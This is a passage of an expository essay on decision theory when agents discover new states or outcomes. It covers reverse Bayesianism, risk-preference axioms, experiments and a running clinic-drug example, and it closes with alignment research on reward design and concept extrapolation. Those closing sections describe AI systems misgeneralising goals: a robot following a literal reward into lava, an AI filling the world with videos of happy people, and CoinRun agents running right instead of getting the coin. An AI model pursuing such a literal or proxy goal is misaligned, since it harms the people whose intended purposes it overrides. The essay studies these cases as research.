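The original theory assumes that every state the agent considered possible stays possible after a new outcome appears. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) drop this assumption. In their example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. The athlete is sure that without the drug they will not compete next month but will be ready next year, and thinks the drug gives them a 50% chance of competing next month. Then the athlete discovers that the drug is highly addictive. Taking it could end their career, which is a new outcome, and they would need rehabilitation, so they certainly couldn't compete next month. The discovery adds a new state and rules out one the athlete had thought possible.

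The revised axiom requires consistent preferences only for states that the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery, so only those states keep their probability ratios. Suppose the clinic finds that every apparent cure by drug B was really dormancy. "Both drugs work" and "only B works" are then impossible, and "only A works" and "neither works" keep their ratio of 2:3.

An agent could reach the same credences in two steps, first adding the new states and then conditioning to remove the old ones. Using two steps instead of one matters if the agent makes a decision between them. An athlete who has thought of the risk to their career but has not yet ruled out competing next month might still take the drug.

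Under this generalization, a discovery can refute an old state but can't change the relative probabilities of the old states that survive. Karni and colleagues defend this asymmetry because evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support, never establish, its truth. That is a weak reason for keeping the ratios between surviving states fixed, since supporting evidence normally changes ratios too. In both the surprise party and cinema examples, the discovery makes an old state less likely relative to another without refuting it.

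### Slight doubt about the prior

Schipper's note of October 2025 describes an agent that follows reverse Bayesianism but appears to violate it. The agent has credences about its own credences. For example, it might be 99% confident in a prior that makes a patient's recovery and non-recovery equally probable, and 1% confident in a prior of 2/3 and 1/3. It acts on the prior it has most confidence in, so it treats the two outcomes as equally probable.

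Then the agent becomes aware of a gene and needs credences in four states. Reverse Bayesianism allows many extensions of each prior. The agent divides its 99% evenly among a hundred extensions of its favourite prior, so each gets 0.99%. It puts the other 1% on a single extension of the other prior, with credences of 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. (The note's example gives (2/4, 1/4, 1/16, 3/16), which must be a misprint because it would make the odds of recovery 3:1 instead of 2:1.) That extension is now the most probable one, so the agent adopts it. An observer sees the odds of recovery rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although the agent has applied reverse Bayesianism to every prior and to its confidence in the priors.

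With more extensions, the initial doubt can be as small as one likes. But the result depends on the agent acting on its single most probable prior, an idea Schipper takes from the economist Pietro Ortoleva. If the agent averaged over its priors, its credence in recovery would be 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 2/3, or about 0.502, both before and after the extension. Schipper presents the procedure both as a possible criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a generalization of it. The generalization may suit what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which can make people reconsider the basis of their earlier beliefs.

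### Testing the rule with urns

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, tested whether people follow the rule. In one experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn holding 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They then estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn, which held 15 balls of a single new value, either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied it into the first. Participants estimated the probabilities again.

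The true probabilities of the original prizes were 0.4 and 0.6, and they fell to 0.32 and 0.48 when the new balls took 0.2, which happen to be the same numbers as the clinic's. Participants lowered their estimates by 0.08 to 0.10 on average for the 80-token prize and by 0.11 to 0.14 for the 190-token prize. The ratio between the two estimates changed by less than 0.04 on average in each of the four groups. The data were 7 to 16 times as probable under the hypothesis of no average change in the ratio as under the alternative the researchers tested.

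Individual participants varied a good deal around the averages. Only about one in five kept the ratio exactly constant. In most groups, about as many participants raised the ratio as lowered it. But in the group that had been warned that new balls might be added and then saw the high prize appear, 61 participants moved it one way and 29 the other, which is unlikely to be chance.

The experimenters warned the participants whose pay the surprise would affect, because promising them that nothing would change would have been deceptive. They told the others that the urn contained "two and only two prizes" and made sure the surprise did not affect payments already at stake. Even among those who were warned, almost everyone's first two estimates added up to 1, which left no probability for an unknown prize.

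In a second experiment, 174 students drew marbles one at a time from four virtual urns and, after each draw, estimated the probability of every colour seen so far and of "any other colour". The ratios again did not depart significantly from constant after correcting for the number of tests, but the evidence was weaker. When a third colour turned up in one urn, 75 of 169 participants kept the ratio constant, but 46 of those 75 had left their old estimates unchanged, possibly because a button let them fill in their previous answers. Participants also gave a new colour and "any other colour" a higher combined probability than they had given "any other colour" alone just before, a bias psychologists call unpacking. According to Becker and colleagues, about a third still expected an unseen colour after the last draw.

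The experiments test the rule in favourable conditions. Anyone can conceive of a ball worth 375 tokens, so drawing one is closer to learning that a null event is possible than to overcoming true unawareness. Adding new balls to an urn also gives no information about the balls already there, whereas Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples depend on discoveries that give information about possibilities already under consideration.

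The published version adds a case in which participants knew that a completely different regime might have replaced the old urn. They eventually abandoned their earlier estimates and formed a new view instead of adding the new event to the old one.

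## Beliefs or values as the part that must change

Reverse Bayesianism changes an agent's credences when its model grows but keeps its values fixed. De Blanc instead takes the new model and its probabilities as given and asks what happens to the agent's values.

### The axiom and the reason for it

For values, Karni and Vierø assume the axiom of invariant risk preferences, under which the agent ranks lotteries over known outcomes as it did before. Suppose the person who was indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam now hears of Tashkent for the first time. They may rank Tashkent anywhere, but they must still be indifferent between Bangkok and that lottery. Their new utility function can therefore keep the old numbers and add one for Tashkent.

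The axiom constrains the clinic's program very little. Lotteries over the two old outcomes differ only in the chance of recovery, so the program satisfies the axiom as long as it still prefers recovery.

In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) keep attitudes to risk and the relative probabilities of old events fixed, so an observer can infer something about new choices from old ones. To explain why they want this, they quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that the standard theory of the consumer could not deal with new products. Lancaster called such a theory "remarkably empty". When a new product appeared, the theory replaced the old utility function with a completely new one, so even a full record of someone's preferences among the old products gave no information about the new preferences.

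This is a reason to hope that the axiom is true, but it isn't evidence that people obey it or an argument that they should. A better defence is that the axiom follows from Karni and Vierø's other axioms, so an agent that breaks it must also break at least one of those.

The same paper shows that the ratio rule for beliefs doesn't depend on expected utility. The agent only needs to use one set of credences to turn each act into a lottery, and then rank the lotteries in some sensible way. Such an agent may reverse its preference between two acts that differ only in old states, which the original theory forbids. Its ranking of lotteries over old outcomes must still stay the same.

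### Testing the axiom

Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested the axiom on 437 people at the University of California, Davis. One of the two researchers had often relied on the axiom in theoretical work and did not expect it to hold in an experiment.

Each participant made 48 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, which varied from $9.00 to $16.50. The lottery was the same in the first 16 choices and the last 16. It had prizes of $0, $4, $13, $14 and $21, worth $13.39 on average. The sure payment at which someone starts to prefer the money to the lottery indicates their attitude to risk. In the 16 choices in between, participants faced a different lottery with prizes of $0, $8, $14, $20 and $25, and five groups had different information about it:

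- 108 people saw all five prizes and how likely each was compared with the others.
- 82 people saw only the top three prizes and had no hint of any others. If they chose the lottery and it paid $0 or $8, the screen announced a surprise.
- 81 people saw the top three prizes and two columns of question marks, so they knew that two prizes were missing.
- 86 people knew that some prizes were missing, but not how many.
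- 80 people saw all five prizes, but not how likely the lowest two were.

The screens showed relative likelihoods, such as one prize being 12 times as likely as another, because probabilities that added up to less than 1 would have revealed that some prizes were hidden.

When participants returned to the original lottery, none of the other groups differed significantly from the fully informed one, and each estimated difference was about one standard error or less. Changes since the first 16 choices didn't differ significantly either, with one exception. Among the 138 people who never switched back and forth between lottery and money as the sure payment rose, the group that had seen all the prizes but not all the likelihoods did change differently. That group faced ambiguity, not unawareness, so this is not evidence against the axiom.

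It is hard to tell how large an effect the experiment could have missed, because the average switching points that Ma and Schipper report, $6.62 to $7.35, can't be dollar amounts. They calculated each person's switching point as the average of two sure payments, and every sure payment was at least $9.00.

Ma and Schipper call their test weak because they tried only one lottery and the hidden prizes were small sums of money. A change in attitudes would still have been strong evidence against the axiom. In an earlier experiment by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, people became more risk averse after facing lotteries with hidden information. Ma and Schipper suggest that those participants, who saw lotteries with seven prizes first and lotteries with only two later, may have suspected further hidden prizes.

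Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, separated the source of unawareness from the measurement of risk attitudes. Their 971 online participants had two minutes to find groups of three cards that fitted a pattern in a hand of 12. Such groups are easy to check but hard to find, and each hand contained 28 of them. Some participants knew this number from the start, while others learned it only afterwards or not at all. Everyone then received $1 and decided how much of it to bet, with an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it. The bet was described to some as a coin flip and to others in terms of the card task. According to the experiment's registration, *Unawareness and risk* (Augusto de Araujo and Piermont, 2019), one digit from a Pennsylvania lottery draw decided both kinds of bet. The digits 0 to 4 won for one description and 5 to 9 for the other, so the odds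 were identical.

Not knowing the number of groups did not by itself affect betting. But people who hadn't known it bet less when the description referred to the cards than when it referred to a coin, while those who had known it from the start showed no such difference.

This could mean that unawareness made people more averse to risk in the situation where they had experienced it. Or they might have doubted the stated odds of a bet based on a task they had just misjudged, in which case their beliefs changed and their values didn't. The amount bet is consistent with either explanation. Neither experiment covers the situation that worries alignment researchers, since $13 meant the same thing to participants throughout.

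### Letting both change

In Karni and Vierø's theory an agent can discover a new outcome, but an old outcome never splits. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows both the states and the outcomes to become finer or more numerous. Each outcome that the agent conceives of is a set of fully detailed outcomes, which the agent need not be able to tell apart, and states work the same way. Six axioms, which reduce to Savage's when awareness never changes, imply that the agent always maximizes expected utility and revises its numbers by three rules:

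- If the agent conceives of certain outcomes both before and after the change, their utilities may change only by a new scale and zero point, so *u*_new = *a·u*_old + *b*, with *a* above zero.
- If it conceives of certain events both before and after, their probabilities all change by the same factor, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough events keep exactly the same probability throughout. They represent objective risk, which Karni and Vierø build into their lotteries.

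The scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so when an agent only adds an outcome, requiring its utilities to stay constant amounts to requiring its risk preferences to stay the same. But Dietrich points out that across many awareness states, generally no choice of scales keeps the utilities constant.

Suppose somebody planning an evening sometimes thinks only of meals and concerts, sometimes only of concerts and football matches, and sometimes only of matches and meals. Each can be ordinary or excellent. When they think of meals and concerts, they value the improvement from ordinary to excellent equally for both. The same is true when they think of concerts and matches. But when they think of matches and meals, they value the improvement twice as much for matches. Any two of these awareness states share only two outcomes and rank them in the same order, so Dietrich's rule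 holds. Yet no single scale fits all three states, because the improvement for matches would have to be worth both the same as the improvement for meals and twice as much.

The rule also lets the agent assign new utilities when an outcome splits. Suppose the clinic's program learns to distinguish full recovery from recovery with lasting fatigue. "Recovers" is no longer one of its outcomes, so the program may give the two kinds of recovery different utilities. Suppose also that everyone who recovers on drug A has lasting fatigue and nobody who recovers on drug B does. If recovery with fatigue has a utility of 0.7, then A has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and B has 0.5. The program switches to B, although its credence that each drug leads to some kind of recovery has not changed.

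Dietrich's model can even represent a reconceptualization, because the new outcomes may cut across the old ones. In one of Dietrich's examples, none of the outcomes and only one of the states survive the change, so the rules for utilities and probabilities have nothing to apply to.

### When old preferences survive translation

De Blanc's map φ connects two models even if they have no outcome in common. Combining it with the economists' concern for beliefs shows when an agent that moves to a new model will value its old acts exactly as before. Neither Karni and Vierø nor de Blanc states this simple result.

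Let P_old(*o*) be the probability that an act leads to the old outcome *o*, according to the old model, and P_new(*n*) the probability that the same act leads to the new outcome *n*, according to the new one. As before, φ(*o* | *n*) is the probability that *n* counts as *o* in the old terms. There are two conditions:

- Values translate: *u*_new(*n*) = Σₒ φ(*o* | *n*) × *u*_old(*o*). This is de Blanc's *U*∘φ.
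- Beliefs project: P_old(*o*) = Σₙ φ(*o* | *n*) × P_new(*n*) for every old act. If the agent translates its new predictions into old terms, it gets its old predictions back.

If both hold, every old act keeps its expected utility. The proof writes out the new expected utility, replaces *u*_new by its translation, and changes the order of the sums:

EU_new = Σₙ P_new(*n*) × *u*_new(*n*)

= Σₙ P_new(*n*) × Σₒ φ(*o* | *n*) × *u*_old(*o*)

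= Σₒ *u*_old(*o*) × Σₙ φ(*o* | *n*) × P_new(*n*)

= Σₒ *u*_old(*o*) × P_old(*o*) = EU_old

Now suppose the clinic's better medical theory has no term for recovery and describes patients only as "infection cleared" or "infection latent". Doctors using the old terms would have found that 90% of patients with a cleared infection and 40% of those with a latent one had recovered. Recovery had utility 1 and non-recovery 0, so the translated utilities are 0.9 for a cleared infection and 0.4 for a latent one. Drug A clears 40% of infections and drug B clears 20%.

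| | Infection cleared | Infection latent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated utility | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| Drug A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Drug B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 |

These are the values the drugs had before, so the program still prescribes A.

De Blanc's method supplies the condition on values. In a refinement, reverse Bayesianism supplies the condition on beliefs, because the credences of the finer states add up to the credence of the old state they replace. An agent that follows both rules in a refinement therefore keeps all its preferences between old acts.

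The condition on beliefs often fails for the good reason that the new model makes better predictions. If the new theory shows that drug B clears half of all infections, B is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and the program should switch to it. The condition also fails in an expansion, because some of the new credence goes to outcomes with no old counterpart.

A worse failure occurs when the new model omits something that mattered. Suppose both drugs clear 40% of infections, but B leaves some of those patients too weak to count as recovered, so its recovery rate is still 0.5. Then no single φ is right for both drugs. With the φ above, the program values both at 0.6, and nothing in the new model explains why it preferred A.

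The corridor has a similar fault. In the old model's terms, an agent in the new middle cell is about equally likely to be in old cell 2 or 3, so its chance of reaching the right end in one step is 0.496 under the old model but zero under the new one.

The condition on values fails whenever the agent or its designers care about a distinction that the old model lacked, such as whether recovery comes with lasting fatigue. Translation would give both kinds of recovery a utility of 1, and the program would stay with A.

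The result also covers only old acts. Suppose a new drug clears 95% of infections but does so much damage that hardly anyone recovers. The program would assign it a value of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875 and rank it above both old drugs. The 90% recovery rate for cleared infections came from patients on the old treatments and may not hold for a new one.

### Experiences that change what people want

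L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* makes the most serious case against stable values. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. In Paul's best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it recommend it, but nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and afterwards the person will have a vampire's preferences. A more ordinary example is having a first child.

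People can't assign a utility in advance to an outcome whose value depends on what it is like to live through it. The experience may also change how much they value familiar outcomes. A new parent may come to care less about a promotion or a trip to Bangkok and more about a night's sleep. This change violates invariant risk preferences, and decision theory doesn't determine whether the choice to have a child should rest on the earlier utilities or the later ones. Translating the old goal with φ always favours the earlier ones.

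The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that an unknown utility is one more thing to be uncertain about. Someone who thinks parenthood has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to them and a 0.3 chance of being worth −5 can value it at 5.5 and compare that with the alternative. Paul objects that these numbers would have to come from other people's experiences, so anyone who decided this way would be setting aside their own point of view on their future. Even if the reply is right, it only addresses outcomes whose value is unknown. For familiar outcomes whose value to a person changes, Pettigrew proposes weighing together the utilities of the person's past, present and future selves.

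A defender of the axiom could instead describe the outcomes more fully. "A trip to Bangkok as a parent of a small child" is a different outcome from "a trip to Bangkok". The parent then hasn't changed how they rank any old outcomes. This saves the axiom, but if every important change in someone's life creates new outcomes, the axiom has few old ones left to apply to.

It also matters whether awareness or experience causes the change. People can conceive of parenthood for years without their values changing, and having a child may be what changes them. Ma and Schipper cite field studies in which people were more risk averse after exposure to violence or war, and one that reported the same of American banks after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. But fear and loss could explain these results without any growth in awareness. Paul's examples refute the axiom only if becoming aware of something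 can itself change what a person wants. That seems possible, for instance when someone first encounters a moral or religious idea, but neither laboratory experiment tested such a case.

Schipper offers a more modest defence of reverse Bayesianism that would also work for invariant risk preferences. Economists often assume that everyone starts with the same prior because this lets them isolate the effect of information, not because they believe it. Holding some attitudes fixed isolates the effect of awareness in the same way. This justifies the axiom as a tool for studying markets and contracts, but it doesn't help an agent whose values have changed decide which values to act on.

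## The utility of outcomes nobody had conceived of

Suppose the clinic's program discovers that drug A makes the disease dormant in 20% of patients and that drug B never does. If A's odds of recovery stay at 3:2 and B's chances don't change, A's probability of recovery falls to 0.48. If *u* is the utility of dormancy, A is worth 0.48 + 0.2*u*, while B is still worth 0.5. A is the better drug only if *u* is above 0.1, and the program's old preferences don't determine *u*.

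Economists find *u* from the agent's choices after the discovery, using lotteries as in the example of the three holiday destinations. If the agent is indifferent between certain dormancy and a lottery with a 70% chance of recovery and a 30% chance of non-recovery, *u* is 0.7. If the agent considers dormancy worse than non-recovery, economists look for a lottery between recovery and dormancy that it finds as good as certain non-recovery. If that lottery is 50:50, *u* is −1. Under the axiom of invariant risk preferences, recovery stays at 1 and non-recovery at 0, so one such comparison completes the utility function.

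This works for a person, who can think about dormancy and form an opinion. The clinic's program chooses using its utility function, so its choices can reveal a value for dormancy only after somebody has added one to that function. The program may also have to prescribe drugs before it discovers dormancy, when its model includes only the possibility that A might do something new.

### A utility for "none of the above"

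In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø give such an agent a way to decide. They add to its list of outcomes an item *x*, meaning "none of the above", which covers everything the agent has not conceived of, whether that is one outcome, many or none. Each state assigns every act either a known outcome or *x*, so two drugs and two known outcomes make nine states. The agent can fully describe four of these states, but can only partly describe the five that involve *x*.

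Suppose that drug B has been in use for decades and the program is certain it has no surprises left. Drug A is new. The three states in which B does something new are then null, which leaves six:

| | Both drugs work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works | A does something new, B works | A does something new, B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | recovers | recovers | does not recover | does not recover | *x* | *x* |
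| Drug B | recovers | does not recover | recovers | does not recover | recovers | does not recover |
| Probability | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If *v* is the utility of the unknown, drug A is worth 0.48 + 0.2*v* and drug B is worth 0.5. This is the same comparison as before, except that *v* now stands for an outcome the program can't describe. A program that is hopeful or only mildly worried about the unknown has *v* above 0.1 and prescribes A, while one with *v* below 0.1 prescribes B. Karni and Vierø's earlier theory has no *x*, so it covers only the first four states, with their original probabilities, and always favours A. The two theories can therefore predict opposite choices even when they agree on the relative odds of the describable states.

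It is hard to say what a preference about *x* could mean. Economists want every bet to be one that somebody could settle, but nobody can deliver "something new" in a state where both drugs do only familiar things. Karni and Vierø call it "too farfetched" to suppose that people have preferences over such promises. If drug A does produce a new outcome, however, *x* has become something definite, and a promise to deliver it makes sense. They therefore allow acts that deliver *x* only in the partly describable states. They don't simply add "something else" to the outcomes of the standard theory, because the agent would then need an opinion about receiving it in every state.

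Most of the axioms are the same as in Karni and Vierø's earlier theory. The important addition is separability, which requires that the agent's ranking of what it might receive in the partly describable states doesn't depend on what it would receive in the describable ones. From these axioms they prove that the agent maximizes expected utility, with one set of credences over all the states, a utility for each known outcome, and a single utility *v* for the unknown.

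An observer can in principle measure *v* much as *u* was measured, by having the agent choose between two contracts that differ only if something new turns up. One contract delivers the new outcome, whatever it is, and the other gives a chance *q* of recovery. The agent's *v* is the value of *q* at which it is indifferent between the two. Karni and Vierø interpret a high *v* as excitement about the unknown and a low *v* as fear of it.

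Their model makes no assumption about whether surprises are good or bad. They contrast it with a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which every favourable surprise is better than any known outcome and every unfavourable one is worse. In that model, an act with any chance of a favourable surprise beats every act with none. With a finite *v*, a small chance of a surprise has only a small effect on an act's value.

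### After the discovery

When the program learns of dormancy, the nine states become sixteen. The four describable states stay the same, and each state that contained *x* splits according to whether each *x* turns out to be dormancy or something still unknown. Under Karni and Vierø's axioms, the ratio rule now applies twice. The four describable states keep their ratios to one another, and so do the events that replace the partly describable states, but probability may shift between the two groups.

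The second group includes whatever the agent still suspects it is missing, and a discovery can weaken or strengthen that suspicion. Before the discovery, the program gave "something new" a credence of 0.2. It might now give dormancy 0.15 and the remaining unknown 0.05, as when explorers fill in a blank region of a map. But the discovery might also persuade it that it understands the disease less well than it thought. If it gave dormancy 0.15 and the remaining unknown 0.3, the total for the four old states would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.55. Karni and Vierø's examples of this second kind of discovery are atoms and the structure of DNA, which answered old questions and raised many new ones. The vocal version of open-minded Bayesianism cannot represent such cases, because it always takes a new theory's credence out of the catch-all.

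No axiom connects *v* to the utility of the thing the agent eventually finds. A program may give the unknown a utility of 0.5, discover dormancy and value it at −3 without violating any axiom. This is reasonable in a single case, since surprises can be unpleasant, but the theory doesn't require *v* to be right on average either. By contrast, when an agent updates by conditioning, its credence today equals the average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. To apply the same test to *v*, the agent would need a list of the things it might discover, which it lacks. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021), which covers many periods, the agent plans with an estimate of its future utility function, knowing that discoveries may change it.

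### Different unknowns for different acts

With a single *v*, the agent feels the same about every surprise, which is hard to believe. People may expect pleasant surprises from using artificial intelligence to read X-rays and terrible ones from using it in war. Vierø (2022) gives this example in *Lost in objective translation* as a reason for changing the model.

Ignoring the difference can make sensible people look irrational. Suppose two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions. Somebody suspects that vaccine 1 has an unknown benefit and vaccine 2 an unknown danger, so they prefer vaccine 1 to no vaccine, and no vaccine to vaccine 2. An economist who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that this person prefers both a vaccine to no vaccine and no vaccine to a vaccine.

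Vierø allows the agent to have several unknowns in mind, such as "something good" and "something terrible". With two of them, the nine states of the clinic example become sixteen, but an outsider can distinguish only the original nine. If a new outcome appears, everyone can see that it was not on the list. Nobody can check which of the two unknowns it is, so no contract can depend on that. Vierø therefore states the theory in terms of the nine states and uses the utilities to represent the difference between the unknowns, so the single number *v* becomes a function of the act and the state.

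A test shows whether somebody has more than one unknown in mind. Suppose two acts lead to the same known outcome in every state except one, where each leads to something unknown. If the person prefers one of the acts, they must expect different things from the two unknowns. The test can't show how many unknowns they have in mind, because an unknown of intermediate value is always equivalent to some lottery between the best and the worst.

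The added realism makes the theory much less informative. In Karni and Vierø's version, the program's choice between drugs A and B limits the possible values of *v*, which helps predict whether it will try another new drug, C. If the unknown has a separate utility for each drug, a choice about A doesn't help predict a choice about C, so Lancaster's complaint about new products applies again.

### Can anyone observe attitudes to the unknown?

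The contracts that would reveal *v* are hypothetical, since no insurer offers to exchange an unspecified new outcome for a chance of recovery. Karni and Vierø return to the question in *Measurements of Attitudes towards Unawareness*, which *The Unawareness Bibliography* listed as an unpublished 2025 paper.

Their 2017 paper already contains a test for whether someone suspects there are unknown outcomes. Suppose a patient would rather bet on a new medicine curing the disease than on the old one, yet takes the old one. If the patient thought cure and failure were the only possible results, taking a medicine would be the same as betting on it, so the patient must have some further result in mind. That result may not be unknown to the patient, who could be thinking of a specific side effect that the economist left off the list.

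Asset prices offer more indirect evidence. In *Unawareness Premia*, Condie, Stentoft and Vierø (2023) adapt a standard model of share prices to investors who suspect that there are events they have never thought of. For such investors, even government debt is not free of risk, since the government might not pay in an unprecedented situation. Using data from 1980 to 2022, they find evidence that unawareness affects the returns investors expect, in addition to the effect of ordinary risk. Any estimate of the size of this premium depends on the pricing model being right about ordinary risk, which economists still argue about.

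Attitudes to the unknown might also explain why many people start businesses and stick with them despite low earnings, which looks like bad judgement. Madotto's doctoral thesis at Bocconi University presents a theoretical model in which people who know their awareness is limited get less value from information. In the model, pessimists about the unknown become less likely to start a business, while optimists experiment less and press on with their projects.

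### A robot that meets lava

Alignment researchers reached the same problem from the designer's side. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, describes a designer who wants a robot to reach pots of gold, preferably along dirt paths rather than across grass. The designer writes a reward function, which gives the robot a score for each kind of ground, and tests it in places that have only grass and dirt. Then the robot goes somewhere with lava. The designer never thought about lava, so the score the function gives it doesn't reflect any preference of the designer's, but a robot that takes the function literally will act on that score.

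Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × P(written reward | true reward, test environment)

The last factor rests on the assumption that designers are more likely to write a reward function if it produces good behaviour, by their true standards, in the places where they test it. The tests give plenty of evidence that dirt is better than grass, but none about lava, because the robot would have behaved the same way in them whatever the designer thought of lava. The robot's credences about lava therefore do not change.

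This alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that the robot loses 1 point for each cell of dirt, that it can cross three cells of lava or go round on eight cells of dirt, and that it assigns equal probability to true scores of −10, 0 and 10 for a cell of lava. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward walks across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence and pick the route whose worst score across the sample is highest. Crossing could lose 30 points and going round loses 8, so it goes round. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered the lava far less often than robots that followed the written reward. This was also true in a harder version, where the robot had only sensor readings and no labels for the types of ground.

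For a single new outcome, planning for the worst case is the same as giving that outcome the lowest utility one considers plausible. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the robot is an agent with a very low *v*. It would avoid a new kind of ground better than dirt as carefully as it avoids lava. Somebody running a clinic this way would never find a drug like sildenafil, which was in trials for another condition when an unexpected side effect led to its development as Viagra.

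The two theories also differ in who is unaware. Karni and Vierø's agent lacks a concept of the new outcome. The robot has a score for lava, or at least sensors that register it, but its designer hadn't thought of lava.

### Extending the old goal

Stuart Armstrong proposes extending the designers' goal to the new case instead of assigning a general value to the unknown. Armstrong calls the breakdown of one world model's concepts in another *model splintering*, and calls carrying a concept safely from one to the other *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that AI alignment requires this extrapolation.

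One of Armstrong's examples is an AI trained on videos of happy people. Two goals fit the training equally well, "people are happy" and "there are videos of happy people", and an AI that adopts the second might fill the universe with videos. Armstrong proposes that the AI notice when its situation is unlike its training, work out the different goals that fit that training, and then act cautiously or ask people which goal they meant.

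The clinic's designers used the word "recovers" for patients who had lost both their symptoms and their infection. In dormancy, the symptoms go but the infection stays. If the designers cared about symptoms, dormancy has a utility of 1 and drug A is worth 0.68. If they cared about the infection, dormancy has a utility of 0 and A is worth 0.48. Drug B is worth 0.5, which lies between the two, so the program should prescribe B for now and ask the designers which they meant. This approach uses more information than a general *v* does because it considers the purpose of the old goal. But it doesn't guarantee that either candidate utility is right. If dormant patients remained infectious for life, the designers might give dormancy a utility below 0.

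In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong put all such cases on a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car is still a car after a change of colour, which has an obvious answer. At the other end are extreme changes of ontology, where it isn't clear what the AI should do. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a case far along this scale, in which an AI learns to run a company from examples of good and bad decisions and their effects on the share price. Even if the AI never tampers with the price itself, it might take the company in a direction so strange that people have no preferences about it, not even vague ones. Asking the designers helps less there, because they would have to form preferences before they could answer.

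*Concept extrapolation key posts*, a guide to Armstrong's writing on the subject, describes concept extrapolation as necessary and almost sufficient for aligning AI. The experiments so far support a much more modest claim. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right during training, so agents tend to learn to run right and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), by Armstrong and colleagues, describes an agent that could go for the coin in the new levels without receiving any reward information there. But both goals, running right and getting the coin, were present in the training levels, and everybody knew that the coin was the right one, so nobody had to value an outcome for the first time.

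### Whose attitude should count?

Karni and Vierø's agent makes decisions for itself, so its hopes and fears are the only ones that matter. The clinic's program has no stake in the outcome. If a high *v* leads it to prescribe drug A, it risks patients' health because of an attitude that somebody may have chosen by accident, for instance by leaving a default value at zero. On a scale where non-recovery is 0, that default treats every surprise as exactly as bad as staying ill.

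It seems better for the program to use the attitude of the people it acts for. This leaves open whose attitude to use, because the designers may be excited about a new drug that frightens the patients. A single attitude also probably won't suit every decision, since people who welcome surprises from a laboratory may not welcome them from a surgeon, which is Vierø's point about acts. Designers could at least choose *v* deliberately for each kind of decision, and have the program report new outcomes so that they can replace *v* with a considered *u*. But the program can report only the new outcomes it detects, and it will not detect dormancy if it classifies every dormant case as "does not recover".

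Alternatively, the program could decline to rank the drugs. If it knows only that *u* lies between −1 and 1, drug A is worth between 0.28 and 0.68. A is better than B for some values of *u* and worse for others, so the program treats the two as incomparable. It can still reject a third drug that is worth 0.25 whatever *u* is. These preferences are incomplete, and Karni and Vierø's first axiom excludes them by requiring the agent to be able to compare any two options. But incomplete preferences describe the program's situation more accurately than a single value of *u* would, because the old goal doesn't determine *u*.

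The drawback is that the program may have no basis for acting. DiGiovanni (2025) takes this argument to its extreme in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, which is about people who choose projects by their effects on everyone, including those in the distant future. DiGiovanni argues that once such people account for the many relevant futures they can't conceive of, they can't say that any strategy is better than another.

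*The Learning Trap*, a reply that uses simulated agents, accepts the incomparability but objects that people tend to respond to it by keeping the status quo, even though an option incomparable with the status quo is not worse than it. One simulated agent chose at random among the options that no other option clearly beat. As it gathered data about them, the number of such options fell from eleven to fewer than two within 100 steps and to one by the end. Over 300 runs, the agent lost almost nothing by respecting every incomparability.

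Random picking teaches an agent something only if it survives its mistakes and gets to choose again. A clinic that gives some patients drug A and others drug B while it is undecided is running a trial, and doctors already have rules for stopping trials. The robot may not survive its first step into the lava. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore needs a second rule for choosing among options it can't compare, and whether that rule should be to experiment, wait or ask depends on how much of the damage can be undone. The designers could have given the robot such a rule in advance without having thought of lava, by instructing it to test any unfamiliar ground with something expendable.

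## Preferences based on properties and reasons

The clinic's old preferences did not determine the utility of dormancy, because the program treated each outcome as a separate item with its own utility. If the program instead valued outcomes for their properties, a new outcome that combined familiar properties could have a value before anyone had thought of it.

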